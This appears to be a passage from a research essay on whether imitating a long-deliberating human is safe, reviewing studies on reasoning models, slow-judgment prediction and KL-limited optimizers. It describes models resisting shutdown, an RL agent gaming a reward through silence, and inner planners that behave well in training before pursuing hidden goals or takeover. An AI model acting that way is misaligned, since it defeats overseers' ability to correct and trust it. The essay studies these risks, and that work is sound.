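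Results from late 2026 suggest that reasoning doesn't generally make models more selfish. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 52% to 57% of the time, compared with 43% to 57% for three older models without built-in reasoning. The reasoning models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones, so they were mostly responding to how their partners behaved.

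The newer models also made fewer plain errors. In a second game, where cooperating is the best choice whatever the other player does, the older models cooperated only about 60% of the time and the newer ones always did. The newer models still did better after de Melo and colleagues reduced their thinking budgets, so at least part of the improvement probably came from training.

The newer models differed most in the last round, when a partner can no longer retaliate. Against generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise took the partner's facial expressions into account. All three are reasoning models, so reasoning alone can't explain the difference. The bakery's lawyer is in the same position as a player in the last round, because the century ends when the contract arrives. A designer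 choosing whom to imitate should therefore look at how candidates treat people they will never deal with again.

### Honesty, shutdown and pressure from others

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found in *Think Before You Lie* that reasoning makes models more honest. They asked models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families what someone should do in dilemmas where honesty has a downside, such as when a manager praises them for a colleague's work and correcting the manager would mean losing a raise. The models favored honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer immediately. They favored it more often after reasoning, and generally even more often as the reasoning grew from one sentence to 64. Reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash more honest, but the length of the reasoning hardly mattered.

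The models' honesty doesn't seem to come from finding good arguments for it, which a person might find too. When another model read the reasoning without the final decision and tried to predict the answer, it was about 97% accurate for honest answers but no better than chance for deceptive ones. Rewording the question, sampling again or adding random noise inside the model also flipped deceptive answers far more often than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that reasoning disturbs the model in a similar way until it settles on its more stable answer, which is usually the honest one. If so, the result depends on which answers are stable in these models, and we can't assume the same ones are stable in a lawyer.

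Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about their developers switching them off. With more reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and hardly changed for DeepSeek R1. Claude and o3 moved in opposite directions, which again suggests that training is the cause. Most of the other safety questions showed flat or noisy trends. The questions were multiple-choice and asked about feelings, so they didn't test whether a model would try to avoid shutdown. The results still show that a short test can miss an attitude that appears only after longer thought. This matters to a designer who tests the lawyer with an hour to think before trusting the lawyer with a century.

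Pressure from other people may matter more than an agent's own interests. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports that instructions to pursue profit made o4-mini about 20 percentage points more permissive at low and default reasoning effort, but only 3 points at high effort. The test was small and preliminary, and models that had previously resisted the instructions still did so at every effort level. A lawyer who works for the bakery faces similar pressure to excuse clauses that save it money, so it is mildly encouraging that more thought weakened the effect.

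*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test of current models, found only a modest gain from longer thinking. It tested 18 models on 240 tasks in which a teammate causes trouble. Even at their lightest reasoning settings, the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic resisted pressure to take unsafe shortcuts at least 93% of the time and always reported misconduct. They did badly in negotiations with a pushy teammate, reaching the best deal for the team only 14% of the time. High reasoning effort, tested on six models, raised the overall score by at most 5.7 points out of 100.

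Extra reasoning clearly makes an agent's work more ambitious. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents tried to improve the way other AI systems learn. The share of their submissions that changed the learning algorithm itself rose from 8% at the lowest effort to 64% at the highest. The benefit came mainly from attempting these deeper changes, not from making each attempt better. People probably behave similarly, since a complete redesign takes time to plan. The lawyer with a century to think may therefore replace the standard form with an arrangement that nobody has tried, which is the kind of contract a scoring program is most likely to misjudge.

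### More variation or less

An agent can fail by doing the same wrong thing every time or by doing something different each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these two kinds of failure by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias, while one that picks a different option each time has a lot of variance. A model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its total error that comes from variance.

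Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the less consistent its errors were. This was true even among attempts at the same question, although the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones. But when the researchers raised the reasoning budget, errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4.

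The second result applies when a designer decides how long the lawyer will think. The first is more useful as a warning sign. If the lawyer takes far longer than usual over one contract, the lawyer's work may depend heavily on chance, and the designer should ask for another attempt.

Inconsistency also grows when a model imitates a long process one step at a time. Hägele and colleagues trained small models to copy the steps of a simple program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The models' errors became less consistent as the steps went on, and larger models reduced their systematic errors (bias) faster than their inconsistent ones (variance). A model imitating the lawyer with a century to think could similarly learn what the lawyer is trying to do but make inconsistent errors in pursuing it.

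Random errors are easier to remove than consistent ones. Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers but doesn't change the bias. If variance makes up 80% of a model's error, averaging four answers cuts the total error by 60%, and half of the remaining error is bias. A designer can't average contracts, but the majority votes in reliability amplification work in much the same way for single questions.

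After a century of thought, the two kinds of error may be hard to tell apart. If small accidents early on lead lawyers to different theories of obligation, each will apply their own consistently, so questioning one lawyer repeatedly won't reveal that accidents shaped the answers.

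## Predicting long thought from records of short thought

Nobody has ever thought about one contract for a century, so a designer has no examples for training a predictor to imitate a lawyer who has. The predictor has to start from people who thought for much less time and infer what they would have concluded with more. Researchers have tried this on a very small scale, predicting what people would believe after a few minutes of thought from training data that came mostly from their first few seconds.

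### From seconds to minutes

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues hoped to train a system on many 30-second judgments and a few slow ones, and have it predict the slow ones. Slow judgments take too long to collect in large numbers. If someone needs five hours to check the facts in a lecture, a million such judgments would take five million hours. The researchers had imitation in mind, and thought that copying human decisions was promising only if the decisions were careful.

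More than 800 people answered two kinds of question. Fermi questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, call for a rough estimate, and people weren't allowed to look anything up. The other questions asked whether a claim by an American politician or journalist was true, and people could search the web. Each person gave a probability and then had two chances to revise it. For Fermi questions, they had 15 seconds for the first answer, 60 more for the second and 180 more for the third, or at most four and a quarter minutes in all. For political claims, they had 30, 90 and 360 seconds, or at most eight minutes.

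The researchers then hid many of the slow answers from the algorithms, as if they had collected only a few. Light masking left 10% of the slow answers in the training data, and heavy masking left 3%. The algorithms had to predict other slow answers, usually without seeing the same person's quick answer to the same question. The score was the average squared difference between the predicted and actual probabilities, so lower scores are better.

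| Method | Fermi, no masking | Fermi, heavy masking | Politics, no masking | Politics, heavy masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm | 0.098 | 0.112 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Use the truth and people's average answer to true or false claims | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Give the truth with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

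The best algorithm cut the error by 29% for Fermi questions but only 10% for politics when all the slow answers were available. It kept about two thirds of these gains under heavy masking, which looks encouraging for using quick judgments in place of slow ones.

Knowing the right answer is very different from knowing what a person will answer. In the bottom row, a system that always predicted the truth did much worse than one that always guessed 50%. So even a predictor that is better at law than the lawyer has to predict the lawyer's mistakes.

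Evans and colleagues considered their dataset inadequate. Slow answers were only a little more accurate than quick ones, partly because people could stop early, so a "slow" answer might have taken less than 30 seconds. The median person answered five questions of each kind, which made it hard to tell skill from luck. There were also fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, too few for the algorithms to learn from the wording which ones people would find hard. The best algorithm for Fermi questions ignored the wording and the person, and pooled everyone's answers to the same question. That method needs existing answers to a question, so it can't predict what people would answer after a century of thought, because no such answers exist.

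The slowest Fermi answers took up to 17 times as long as the quickest. A century is about 12 million times as long as the slowest answers. Longer records would help, but they could easily miss rare changes in what people value. Suppose a designer records 1,000 lawyers for a year each, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance that year of adopting a theory that justifies ruining millers, as in the earlier example. There is a 90% chance that none of them does, and the designer could then hardly tell from the records whether these lawyers differ from ones who never change.

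### What newer models of people can predict

Language models can do much more with the wording of a question than the algorithms of 2018 could, and psychologists have used one to predict people's choices across a wide range of experiments. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments.

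They tested the resulting model, also called Centaur, on people whose choices it hadn't seen. It typically gave about 64% probability to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. It beat those specialized models in all but one experiment. It also worked in some new situations, such as predicting choices in a game about magic carpets after training on a version about spaceships looking for treasure. Its uncertainty about a choice helped to predict how long people took to make it.

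Logical reasoning was harder to predict, and Binz and colleagues had left all experiments on it out of Centaur's training data. Centaur typically gave people's actual answers a probability of only 19%, though Llama gave them 15%. In another test, Centaur was 64% accurate at predicting human responses in economic games but only 35% accurate for an artificial player. Binz and colleagues took this as a sign that Centaur is humanlike, because people in the original study also found the artificial player harder to predict. The result should also concern a designer, because a person who has thought for a century might behave more like the artificial player than like the people in the data.

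Centaur could probably help predict which of two standard clauses the one-hour lawyer would choose. But its data consist of choices people made in psychology experiments, and they don't show what the same people would choose after years of thinking.

### Copying someone who learns

More data might not be enough. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a system trained only to imitate can copy what a person knows at one time but not how that person learns over months and years. Training a language model adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. Developers normally freeze the weights before anyone uses the model, so after that it can only work with the text it is given, whereas a person's brain changes as they study. A model may therefore imitate Joe well both today and after a month of introductory category theory (a branch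 of mathematics), but Byrnes doubts that it can imitate Joe's learning in a way that extends to years spent creating a new field.

Byrnes imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices and how to multiply them. But the model performs a fixed number of processing steps for each token it writes, and its weights don't change between tokens, so it has to work through the textbook material again for every token. A commenter replied that the model could write itself explanations that later steps would process quickly, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write better ones. Byrnes answered that these explanations would only be more textbook material. Nobody had run the experiment. The abilities of current AI systems don't settle the question either, because developers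 train them by reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

Byrnes had already argued about this with a defender of imitation, using the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself. Suppose we train AlphaZero to a grandmaster's chess rating of 2,500 and show a language model every stage of its improvement. Could the language model, with its weights frozen, continue that improvement to a rating of 3,500, far beyond any human? The defender said it certainly couldn't, but thought a future imitator could if it played about as many games as AlphaZero.

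The defender's main argument was that people learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person would learn too. A designer could search a family of learning methods for the one that best matches how the person learns, and the imitator could use it to update its own weights. Byrnes worried that the designer would attach a different learning method, which would undermine the safety argument for imitation. For example, a program might learn to play Pac-Man by copying people who are nice to the ghosts. If it then learns to maximize its score, it will soon stop being nice to them.

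The same could happen to the miller. If the imitator learns by whatever method produces the highest-scoring contracts, that method determines what it cares about in year 73. If it learns the way the lawyer does, its values may still drift, but only as the lawyer's would.

Byrnes then asked why, if this kind of imitation works, we couldn't just run a million copies of Joe at 100 times normal speed. The defender replied that it might be hard to imitate a person faithfully for 1,000 years, and that it isn't clear what the right answer would be, because nobody has lived that long. So even the defender, who was much more optimistic about imitation, didn't want to depend on a demonstrator who thinks for a very long time.

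### Predicting a person under a stated condition

A designer might hope to avoid the shortage of records by describing the lawyer instead. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that has learned to predict text, and perhaps images, from the whole world. Whereas a system trained to imitate the lawyer learns from what the lawyer did, this model is given a condition and predicts what someone would observe if the condition held. For instance, the condition might be that a researcher starts a project, and the model has to predict what the researcher has produced a year later. To do this well, it has to work out what happened during the year.

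A designer could condition the model on something that has never happened, for example by giving it the first line of a flour contract and a note saying that the contract's author has thought about it for a century. But the model would then predict the text most likely to follow such a note, and the most likely author of that text is a fiction writer who has spent perhaps an afternoon on it.

Hubinger and colleagues found a mild version of this problem in GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is no single solution. When they presented the text as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, it wrote in the introduction that the report would present a full solution. They couldn't tell whether this text was the model's best attempt at a full solution. GPT-3.5 also tended to treat text with a future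 date as if someone had written it in the present.

A developer could teach a model to predict the future by training it on records in chronological order. But most of that training would probably involve predicting only a short time ahead, and Hubinger and colleagues think this makes the model less likely to simply generalize to longer gaps. They suggest that developers could extend the gap gradually. This might work for gaps of months or a few years, but developers would have to wait a hundred years to check a prediction made a century ahead.

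The model might also predict that an AI wrote the contract. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely played by two exceptional people, but by 2022 such a game was almost certainly the work of a computer. Similarly, if a designer asks for work that no human could plausibly have produced, the model may predict what a powerful AI would write, and that AI may be hostile.

Suppose the model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hidden AI exists and would fake the note, and a 1 in a billion chance that a person really has thought for a century. It will then treat the AI as a million times more likely to be the author. The lawyer's harm rate becomes irrelevant, because the model is predicting what the AI would write rather than what the lawyer would.

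Hubinger and colleagues therefore limit their proposal to work that a group of very capable people could do in perfect conditions within a reasonable time, such as five years. Five years is still much longer than the bakery's lawyer normally gets, and it seems a far more sensible target than a century.

A designer also cannot safely reach a century of thought by joining 20 five-year predictions together. If the model's first answer becomes part of the next condition, five years of legal work will seem to have been done overnight, which again suggests that an AI did it. For the same reason, Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about most schemes that divide a problem among many predicted people and pass answers between them. They think running separate predictions side by side is safer, but then none of the predicted lawyers can build on what another has learned.

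### When the predictor can't do the thinking

Even a predictor that models the right person may be unable to reproduce their reasoning. Suppose a person and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI can't use the person's method. If the AI learns to predict how the person fills in a grid, its predicted grids will usually be wrong.

The predictor's outputs may still look convincing. If it gets each of 50 blank squares right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it completes about one grid in 70,000 correctly. To solve the puzzle reliably, a quantilizer would have to select from only the best 1/70,000 of these grids, and selecting this strictly could also make any other rare output up to 70,000 times as likely. For a contract with a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, that raises the upper bound on the chance of harm to 7%.

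Under a KL penalty with a budget of 11.2 nats, the AI can instead solve the puzzle by its own method every time and hand in the correct grid. This is harmless in Sudoku, where a correct grid is correct however the AI found it. But a contract written by some other method may score highly and still lack what the lawyer's own way of thinking would have contributed, such as a habit of asking what happens to the miller.

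Having the person write down each step would help, because the predictor might manage single steps even when it can't reproduce the whole solution. Evans and colleagues suggested similar methods, such as having people write out their reasoning or recording their web searches. But nobody can record the steps that the hypothetical person would take in year 73 of thinking.

One researcher thought Christiano's indirect normativity was worth exploring, but asked what should count as a valid approximate prediction of very long deliberation if an exact one takes too much computing power. The researcher thought this would be hard to specify without finding some other way to choose an AI's goal. Christiano replied that the AI can consider all the conclusions the person might reach and choose the action that scores best on average, so it doesn't need to predict a single conclusion.

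This is a good answer for an AI with a goal, but an imitator has to produce an actual contract. One predicted contract might differ from the lawyer's only in the delivery day, and another only in a word that lets the bakery ruin the miller. To judge which is the better approximation, we have to know what matters in a contract, and the bakery was relying on the lawyer to know that.

The usual training methods don't make this distinction. Suppose the century lawyer would write a ruinous contract one time in a million, and the predictor assigns this a probability of one in a thousand. The KL divergence of the predictor from the lawyer can be as small as 0.001 nats, so by the usual measure the predictor is almost perfect. But an imitator that samples from it would write ruinous contracts a thousand times as often as the lawyer.

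### What an optimizer can do with the predictor's doubts

The danger increases if an optimizer uses the predictor as its base distribution. Cohen and colleagues note that an optimizer can be close to the predictor, and the predictor close to the trusted person, while the optimizer is nothing like the person. For example, if the person would never do something but the predictor gives it a 1% chance, an optimizer can do it 1% of the time without penalty.

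Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor. It considers every program that might produce the person's behavior, and halves a program's initial weight for every extra bit of length. After seeing some data, it shifts weight toward the programs that predicted them well. Nobody can actually build this predictor, but we can think of it as the limit of careful and open-minded prediction. The proof goes roughly as follows:

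1. Take any program that predicts the lawyer's recorded behavior.
2. Write a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever earns a nearly perfect score.
3. The twin needs extra code to describe the event, the score and a search for high-scoring actions. If this takes n bits, the twin starts with at least 2⁻ⁿ times the weight of the original.
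4. The two programs make the same predictions about every record, so no amount of past data changes this ratio.

When the event happens, the predictor therefore gives at least a 2⁻ⁿ chance to behavior aimed at a high score. An optimizer can switch completely to that behavior with a KL divergence from the predictor of at most n bits, or 0.69n nats, even if the lawyer would never behave that way. If the score has flaws, as any program for scoring contracts probably will, the behavior may be disastrous.

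Suppose the extra code takes 30 bits, so the predictor gives the behavior a chance of about one in a billion. Someone who samples from the predictor will almost certainly never see it. But an optimizer that always switched to it would diverge from the predictor by only about 21 nats, so one limited to 4.6 nats can switch at least 22% of the time. A real search program would need much more code, but even at 300 bits the optimizer could switch 2% of the time. A quantilizer that keeps the best 1% of finished contracts does much better, because it can raise the behavior's chance to at most about one in ten million.

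More records help very little. As records accumulate, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, so the twin needs a longer description of its event. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest such description grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

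They also tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. A copy of the model played a student in a written conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The agent received a reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and a KL budget for the whole conversation limited how far the agent could diverge from the original Mixtral.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. This usually made the student say nothing too, and the scoring program gave an empty reply a neutral score, half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing it used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent could only partly produce this silence.

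If the base distribution gives a behavior a probability of about 1 in 22,000, an optimizer can produce it every time with a KL divergence of 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." So the agent probably stayed much closer to Mixtral than to the people whose writing Mixtral was trained on. Longer conversations didn't make it behave any better, even though the same total KL limit allowed less divergence per token. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

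The experiment shows that an optimizer can find behavior to which the predictor assigns low probability and then rely on the predictor to continue it. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian predictor and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to how well it scores.

### Every day is a new situation

A designer can hope that new events will be rare for an ordinary lawyer, because most flour contracts resemble earlier ones and the records can include some droughts and strikes. But at some point the century lawyer will have thought about one contract for longer than anyone in the records. This new event is certain to happen and very easy to describe. A designer can't tell from the records whether the lawyer will remain careful from then on.

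Plain imitation also gets harder as the century goes on. If a predictor builds up the century by sampling one day after another, each sampled day becomes part of the lawyer's past. Suppose the predictor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of adding an idea the real lawyer would never have had. Over 36,500 days, the chance of this happening at least once is 97%. The real lawyer might recover from a strange idea, but the predictor would have to predict that recovery for someone whose memories no real person has had.

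A designer can record how a real lawyer responds to the notes that one-day lawyers pass on, even if those notes are unlike anything an ordinary lawyer has read. This strengthens the case for short sittings, because no one can record how a lawyer would respond after 72 years of private thought.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious predictor. It keeps every reasonably plausible explanation of the person's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one explanation gives a fixed-price contract a 50% chance and a contract tied to the wheat market a 50% chance, while another gives them 30% and 70%. The cautious predictor uses 30% and 50%, and asks the lawyer for help with the remaining 20% probability. If one of the plausible explanations is correct, the predictor never overestimates the chance of any action, so a KL limit based on it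 is at least as strict as one based on the real lawyer.

Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a summary of the 2018 project, describes the similar aim of building a system that recognizes unfamiliar situations and either asks a person or does something known to be safe. Cohen and colleagues report that requests for help become rarer over time because the predictor learns from the answers.

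This works for the one-hour lawyer because the designer can phone the lawyer and ask. But by year 73 of an imagined century, plausible explanations of the lawyer's behavior will give conflicting predictions about almost everything, and nobody can say which is right. A properly cautious imitator would therefore stop soon after the records run out, and the bakery would get a contract written with only about as much thought as a real person has had time for.

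## Whether the predictor must contain an optimizer of its own

A good predictor of the lawyer has to reproduce some of the lawyer's planning. To predict the next clause, it has to work out how the lawyer would get the bakery through a failed harvest. In the thread *Just Imitate Humans?*, a defender of imitation said that something would have gone very wrong if a system that copies people contained no planner. People are weak, lazy and cautious optimizers, and a copy should be too. If this planning leads to harm, the lawyer would have caused that harm too, so it is already included in the harm rate.

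The worry is an inner optimizer with goals that the lawyer doesn't have. For example, part of the predictor might search for ways to obtain more computers, and predict the lawyer accurately only as long as accuracy helps with that. If a false prediction would help more, the predictor could give the bakery a contract that hands control of its accounts to a stranger. The lawyer would never have written that contract, so the lawyer's good character doesn't protect the bakery.

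### Predicting a mind and being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of every text on the internet. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever wrote "3,599, 59, 61" only had to multiply 59 by 61, but someone who has read as far as 3,599 has to find its factors to predict the rest. With 300-digit primes, a computer can still multiply almost instantly, but no known method could factor the result. By the usual measure of error, a predictor that spreads its guesses over all 300-digit primes loses nearly 1,000 bits on the first one. A predictor that could factor would lose at most one bit, because it wouldn't know which prime comes first.

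So predicting human text can require more than human intelligence. Yudkowsky adds that it would be surprising if systems trained on such a different and harder task ended up thinking as people do. Critics mostly accepted that the task is this hard, but one objected that describing the training task doesn't describe the trained system. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that an AI predicts the next token on the same level that a person predicts the next thing they will sense, and that this tells us little about how either thinks.

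Predicting what a person will do can be harder than being that person, even when no one is hiding a number from the predictor. Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, explains this with a program that behaves like a person. Sampling an action takes one run of the program, but finding the probability of a particular action can take very many runs.

Suppose such a program reproduces the lawyer. It first flips 33 coins, which stand for accidents such as which old case comes to mind, and those flips determine everything else. One run takes a second and produces one contract. The predictor is given the first half of a contract that the real lawyer wrote, and must give the probability that the next clause fixes the price. The obvious method runs the program on every combination of coin flips, keeps the runs that match the first half, and finds the fraction of those in which the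 next clause fixes the price. Running all 2^33 combinations, about 8.6 billion, takes 272 years.

Training usually requires these probabilities. The designer scores the predictor by the probability it gave to what the lawyer wrote, because comparing one sampled contract with the real one would reveal little. Even an excellent predictor would rarely produce exactly the same text. No network can spend 272 years on a clause, so training rewards shortcuts, such as working backward from the clauses to what the lawyer probably had in mind, which the lawyer never has to do. Wyeth uses Yudkowsky's image of an alien actress, who has to be smarter than the person she plays.

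Inferring the thoughts behind clauses takes intelligence, so the argument seems right about ability. But Wyeth notes that such a process might not form any long-term aims beyond prediction. It can stop once it has predicted the next clause.

Longer deliberation widens the gap. If each day of thought adds 33 coin flips, a century adds about 1.2 million, and nobody could work backward from the finished contract to what happened in year 12. The gap disappears if the lawyer is deterministic, because the same circumstances then always lead to the same contract, and a single run shows what the lawyer will write.

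### From good prediction to power

In 2008 Yudkowsky gave a more direct argument that prediction could be dangerous, which Cohen and Hutter reconstruct in order to reject. Very good prediction requires choosing what to pay attention to, and the goal of those choices is accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and its resources. A process that directs the predictor's attention well enough might therefore discover this and seize control.

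Cohen and Hutter answer that such a process needs a model of what its own choices do, and that two models fit its experience. In the simple one, its choices affect only a calculation, which ends when the prediction comes out. In the complicated one, they also affect a physical computer on Earth, and through it the rest of the world. Engineers build computers so that calculations don't affect their surroundings, so nothing in the process's experience requires the complicated model. The predictor may contain a detailed model of Earth, since it has to predict people who live there. But it would need extra machinery to represent how its own choices could change Earth, and that machinery wouldn't have improved any past prediction.

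This reply is good for a predictor that learns from a fixed set of records, but weaker for a system that predicts a century of thought one day at a time, because each predicted day becomes part of the input for the next. If training continues during those predictions, a process that models the lasting effects of its choices may predict better than one that doesn't.

Yudkowsky argued more briefly in 2023 that anything that can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must be able to reason that way itself. Cohen and Hutter accept this but point out that computing a plan is different from carrying it out. To predict a lawyer who is plotting against the miller, the predictor may have to work out the plot. It then stores the plot and uses it to predict the lawyer's next sentence. Money moves only if that sentence causes someone to move it, and in that case the predictor has correctly imitated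 a dishonest lawyer.

### A planner that behaves well during training

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors described how training could produce an optimizer that the designer didn't ask for. Training repeatedly adjusts a neural network's parameters to improve its score. If planning leads to a good score, training may produce a network that plans, and its goal may differ from the designer's.

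Cohen and Hutter adapt the argument to imitation. Suppose the network contains a planner whose goal is not accurate prediction and which understands that it is in training. If it predicts badly, training will change its parameters and perhaps its goal. It therefore predicts the lawyer's clauses faithfully, keeps its parameters, and waits until the bakery relies on the network before pursuing its goal. During training, it scores as well as an honest imitation.

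The 2019 paper claimed only that this could happen, and Cohen and Hutter object that its examples involve reinforcement learning instead of imitation. They also doubt that the planner would come to understand its situation, because a process that only helps to predict the next clause does not need to model a world that continues after its next parameter update, or to represent which part of that world it is. This objection seems weaker for a predictor trained on the internet, because a lot of text there describes how developers train networks and then release them.

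Cohen and Hutter's other objection is that the planner has too little to do during training. The network must contain a part that works out what the lawyer would write, and the planner's only useful job is to approve that part's output, which takes no intelligence. Training should therefore replace the planner with something that always approves, or put its parameters to better use. The planner can't prevent this by choosing its behavior carefully, because it has only one acceptable choice, which gives it no control over how training changes thousands of parameters.

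A defender of imitation in *Just Imitate Humans?* used a simplicity argument to reach a similar conclusion. An imitation that understood how its values differ from the lawyer's would have to contain an accurate model of the lawyer. A simpler program could use only that model.

Cohen and Hutter say their point about the idle planner isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. If different parts of a network share parameters, the planner and the honest part may overlap, so that training can't weaken one without affecting the other. They expect the planner to fade even then, just as a network that had learned to recognize both pictures and music would lose its ability to recognize music if all further training used pictures. But at least one real model reportedly shares parameters in this way. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover,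 2026) mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that sends its data through the same layers several times.

### Simple explanations that contain agents

Christiano argued in 2016 that some of the simple explanations that an ideal predictor favors may contain agents who would exploit this preference. Cohen and Hutter retell the argument roughly as follows:

1. Some simple programs describe whole universes in which intelligent beings evolve.
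2. The beings realize that a predictor elsewhere may be considering their universe as an explanation of its data.
3. They broadcast data of the kind that an important and exploitable world might produce, and by luck it matches the lawyer's records.
4. The predictor now takes their universe seriously, so the beings can insert a well-timed mistake, such as a contract that gives them influence over our world.

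Christiano considered the argument only possibly correct for the systems that people will build.

The dispute is about how much information each explanation needs. Suppose it takes 500 bits to specify where in our universe the lawyer's records are. Beings who consider only important and exploitable places might need only 100, because they have fewer to choose from. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor can save the same number of bits without the beings, by assuming that its data come from an important and exploitable place. If the beings and their scheme take 50 bits more to describe than that assumption does, their explanation gets about one part in 10^15 of the weight.

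A defender of Christiano could answer that "important and exploitable" is complicated to spell out, and that a simple universe might produce beings who already have the idea. If this makes the explanation 50 bits shorter instead of 50 bits longer, the odds reverse. Nobody knows how to count these bits. Cohen and Hutter add that anyone who finds the beings the simplest explanation should apply the same reasoning to their own life and conclude that something like Descartes' demon has been feeding them their experiences. This makes the argument hard to accept, but it doesn't identify an error in the counting.

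One researcher made a related argument about neural networks. A full description of a brain is very long, but much of it follows from other facts, such as that evolution favored brains that save energy. A program that infers the lawyer's habits from such facts may therefore be simpler than one that contains the whole brain. The researcher suspected that anything able to reason so well must also pursue goals. Training might then favor an agent that works out what the lawyer is like over a plain copy of the lawyer. The researcher expected this to happen before AI could do any task that needs such reasoning, but couldn't name a task to watch for.

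David Krueger's simpler worry, discussed in *Just Imitate Humans?*, was that a predictor might settle on a superhuman planner because "plan as well as possible" is a shorter instruction than "plan as a person would, with human habits and blind spots". The reply was that the records quickly rule this out, since no lawyer on record behaves like a superhuman planner, which might take over the world to prevent a breach of contract rather than spend hours rewriting a clause. Suppose the superhuman explanation starts with a 100-bit advantage, and each recorded decision is ten times as likely under the human explanation. After about 30 decisions the two are level, and six more make the human explanation roughly a million times as likely as the superhuman one.

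Krueger thought this was a very good argument but wasn't sure it applied to neural networks, which may learn in sudden steps. A network might learn to plan before it learns to plan like a person, and it could be dangerous in between. A designer can avoid that period by not using the network until its training is over.

There are no records from the later decades of the lawyer's century that could rule out a false explanation. An explanation in which the lawyer becomes a superhuman planner in year 73 fits today's records perfectly, like the twin programs in the 2024 proof by Cohen and colleagues. A real lawyer might also plan far better after a century than anyone has so far, which would make the two explanations harder to tell apart even with records.

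### What ordinary lives can show

These replies rest on the argument that no human has ever taken control of humanity, so an imitator that did would be imitating humans very poorly. Cohen and Hutter therefore set a high standard of proof for any account of how imitation causes extinction.

Roughly 100 billion people have lived and none has taken over the world, so we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 33 billion lives. But almost none of them had the opportunity. If 10,000 people have ruled something big enough to make an attempt possible, the same calculation gives a rate below 1 in 3,300 for people in that position. And since no one is known to have lived past 122, we have no data on people who have thought for several centuries.

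If a person with centuries to think might seize power, predicting a takeover could be accurate and wouldn't require an inner optimizer. If we don't know what such a person would do, nobody can use a predicted takeover to tell a bad imitation from a good one, and pressure to be indistinguishable from the demonstrator only helps if someone or something can tell the two apart.

Another of the replies has the same weakness. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a text predictor that comes to treat its own output as the story of an AI taking over, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author couldn't write a plan that works in the real world, so an accurate imitation of the author couldn't either. That holds for an author with an afternoon to write, but a predictor might have to produce a much better plan if the author it imitates has a thousand years.

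The conclusion also covers only human extinction, which is less than a bakery needs. People often ruin each other in business, so a system that ruined the miller could still be an excellent imitation of a human. The premise does fit a lawyer who works for one day, for whom a takeover in the middle of a flour contract would be wildly out of character.

### Which comes first

An inner optimizer could eventually matter a great deal but hardly matter for the systems that a designer would use. One researcher distinguished optimization that results from imitation from optimization that produces it. In the first case, a network plans because it is copying someone who plans. In the second, it predicts people because doing so serves some goal. The researcher expected real networks to be messy mixtures of the two.

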